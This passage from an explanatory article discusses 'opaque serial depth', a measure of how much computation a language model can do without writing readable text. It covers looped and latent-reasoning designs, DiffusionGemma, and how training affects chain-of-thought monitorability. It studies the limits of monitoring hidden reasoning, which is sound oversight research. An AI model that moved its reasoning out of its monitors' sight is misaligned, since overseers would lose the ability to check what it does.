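| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer texts raise the bound very little. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 8.

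Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound in seconds, although its results for these models are about 28 percent higher. They used it on a 91-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks. The bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque depth than ordinary ones.

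The newer Gemma 4 family doesn't fit this conclusion. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same program of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, but only 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. Both figures are upper bounds, so part of the difference may come from the program missing shortcuts in one design and not the other.

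### Deciding what counts as readable

Any such figure depends on which parts of a computation people can read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on how language models learn to write. A model first learns to imitate material made by people, so its words should mean roughly what people mean by them.

Under their rule, a point in the computation is readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce its outputs there from human material, which includes code, images and audio. Every token it can output there must have gotten its meaning from that learning. Developers must also not have changed the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

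A model that reasons in newly invented tokens fails the test because those tokens never had a human meaning. A model that feeds back a blend of words, such as 60 percent "cat" and 40 percent "dog", also fails because no human text contains such blends. Training also must not send gradients back through the readable points, because it would adjust them to suit the next layer instead of a human reader.

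### Layer count and opaque depth

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues estimate opaque depth as roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the activations and S is the length of the text in tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs.

For a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the bracketed sum is 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the depth is about 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth to about 10,320. Doubling the width raises it only to about 5,400, and doubling the text length only to about 5,220.

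Opaque depth should therefore follow layer count closely, and Sheffield and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across open-weight models. One exception was Kimi-K3, which has much more opaque depth per layer because some of its layers pass information along the text differently from ordinary attention. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was another, but the researchers attribute this to a flaw in their definition, which gives full weight to long chains of operations that each take very little compute.

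They also found that opaque depth has grown slowly in recent years. No open-weight model that reasons in text had an opaque depth above 17,000. Developers have instead lengthened models' reasoning by having them write more, which leaves opaque depth almost unchanged.

Depth figures from different teams are not directly comparable. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, so several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' operations can merge into one. Under this rule, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B contribute 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 = 1,922, less than half of the 4,490 in the table above. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

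### Looped and recurrent designs

In some designs, the number of layers doesn't determine how many steps a model can take before writing. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some or all of its layers several times before writing each token. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input without writing anything in between.

| Design | Longest unread computation | Opaque depth |
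|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass through the layers | That of one pass |
| Looped transformer | k passes before each token | About k times as much |
| Latent reasoning | n passes before any text | About n times as much |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | Everything that shaped the memory | No fixed limit |

A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than a standard one. If developers replace 120 layers with 60 layers that run twice, opaque depth stays about the same while the number of separate layers halves. But running the loop more often is easy, and Sheffield and colleagues say that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth in standard models. Latent reasoning could add far more depth, since 1,000 unwritten steps would multiply it by 1,000.

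Not every recurrent design has a high opaque depth. Mamba's, for instance, is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's. Mamba usually passes an unreadable state from each token to the next, in a chain as long as the text. But the same function can also be computed mostly in parallel, with a much shorter chain, and opaque depth is defined by the shallowest circuit.

### OpenAI's statement about its models

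In September 2026, reports that OpenAI had used looping in its GPT-6 Astra model alarmed some safety researchers, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). Several worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the method.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X on 2 September that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes a translation of the post, and Sheffield and colleagues quote the English sentence.

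If the statement is right, Astra is far from the thousandfold increase that latent reasoning could bring. But the statement only gives Astra's depth relative to GPT-4's, not the depth itself or how it compares with the models just before Astra. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If the previous model had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has nearly twice GPT-4's, depth almost tripled between the previous model and Astra.

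### A model whose unwritten state turned out to be readable

How much of the reasoning in DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, is hidden depends heavily on what counts as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token at a time. Each step passes the next one the current draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the likely tokens.

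If nobody can read these vectors, all 48 steps count as one opaque computation. Engels and colleagues calculated an opaque serial depth of up to 608,016 in that case, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read the vectors, the depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut the higher figure to about a third.

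To find out which figure was appropriate, the researchers limited the information each vector could carry. They kept precise probabilities only for the eight most likely tokens at each position or, in another version, for tokens with a probability above 3 percent. Neither limit reduced the model's scores on tests of coding, maths and science. Most of the tokens above 3 percent matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one. The vectors were mostly drafts of the answer rather than a separate line of reasoning.

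Engels and colleagues also found that monitors could learn roughly as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. But it is harder to follow how DiffusionGemma reaches an answer, because every token in the block can change at every step and later tokens can influence earlier ones.

Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a model with high opaque depth, because the blends have no counterpart in human text. They doubt that tools for reading internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect these tools to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on how developers designed and trained this model. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to classify a design by what people can read in one model today or by what the design would permit in future.

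### What the measure leaves out

Written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable token is a snapshot of part of the model's state, not an explanation of the whole algorithm. In the doubling example, the text "35, 515, 8,195" could come from applying the rule step by step or from using the shortcut, and it fits both equally well. A low opaque depth limits how much computation can happen between readable tokens, but it doesn't make those tokens a faithful account of the computation.

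Sheffield and colleagues' version also doesn't account for most of what later training does to the text. If a model's reasoning gradually turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning, the text still counts as readable. They chose this so that a company can calculate the depth before training begins. Two models can therefore have the same opaque depth even if one writes clear English and the other writes text that nobody can follow.

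Training can also change how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity after initial training reason better without written steps. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between low perplexity and ability without written reasoning. A company could therefore keep the number of layers constant and still produce a model that does more of its reasoning unseen.

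Opaque depth limits how much hidden reasoning a model can do, but it isn't evidence that such reasoning happens. Some hidden reasoning certainly does happen, since circuit tracing showed Claude 3.5 Haiku using Texas as an unwritten step between Dallas and Austin. But a model may use only a fraction of its available depth, and later layers often change the signal only slightly.

Testing what a model can do when it must answer immediately comes closer to measuring hidden reasoning itself. Sheffield and colleagues support such tests, but note that the results depend on how hard testers try to draw out the ability and can't be known before the model is trained. They therefore recommend using opaque depth alongside these tests.

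### What looping gains

Looping runs the same layers repeatedly, which gives a model more steps (passes through a layer) without more parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Google researchers found that on many reasoning tasks, a few looped layers came close to an ordinary model with the same total number of steps. For example, 6 layers run four times would be compared with 24 separate layers. Some of the benefit of depth on these tasks therefore comes from doing more steps rather than from having different weights at every step.

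The evidence from commercial models is harder to interpret. Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that combines logic puzzles with generalisation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. The two models may also differ in size and training, so we can't attribute the whole gain to looping.

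In principle, a loop could also help with problems longer than those in training. Suppose a looped model trained on problems of up to 12 steps has learned to apply the doubling rule once per pass. It could solve a 20-step problem in 20 passes, whereas a standard model with 12 layers would need to use the shortcut or write out some steps.

This works only if the learned step stays accurate when repeated. If each pass is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, all 12 passes are right 89 percent of the time, but all 100 passes are right only 37 percent of the time. A standard model that writes down each result can also keep going, with the same risk of accumulating errors, but a person can look through its written results for the first mistake.

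### Opaque depth and shifted data

The three papers that calculate opaque depth compare architectures, but they don't compare how much accuracy models lose when the data change. Sheffield and colleagues are concerned that people will find deeper models harder to oversee, which is different from claiming that those models will fail more often.

Opaque depth in a standard transformer is nearly proportional to layer count, so earlier experiments on depth provide some indirect evidence about its effects. In Petty and colleagues' largest family of language models, the 24-layer model had roughly 24 times the opaque depth of the one-layer model. The deeper models usually did better on new combinations of words. Adding a second layer also improved the bracket models' performance on new strings, but adding a third did not. Neither result suggests that greater opaque depth generally makes a model brittle,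 but these were small models that did not write out their reasoning.

A looped model would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train versions that run their layers once, twice or eight times per token, with the same number of parameters and the same training data, then compare their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They could also have each version write out its reasoning and ask people to predict its errors from the text. If accuracy held up with more loops but people's predictions got worse, the extra depth would be making errors harder to predict without making them more common.
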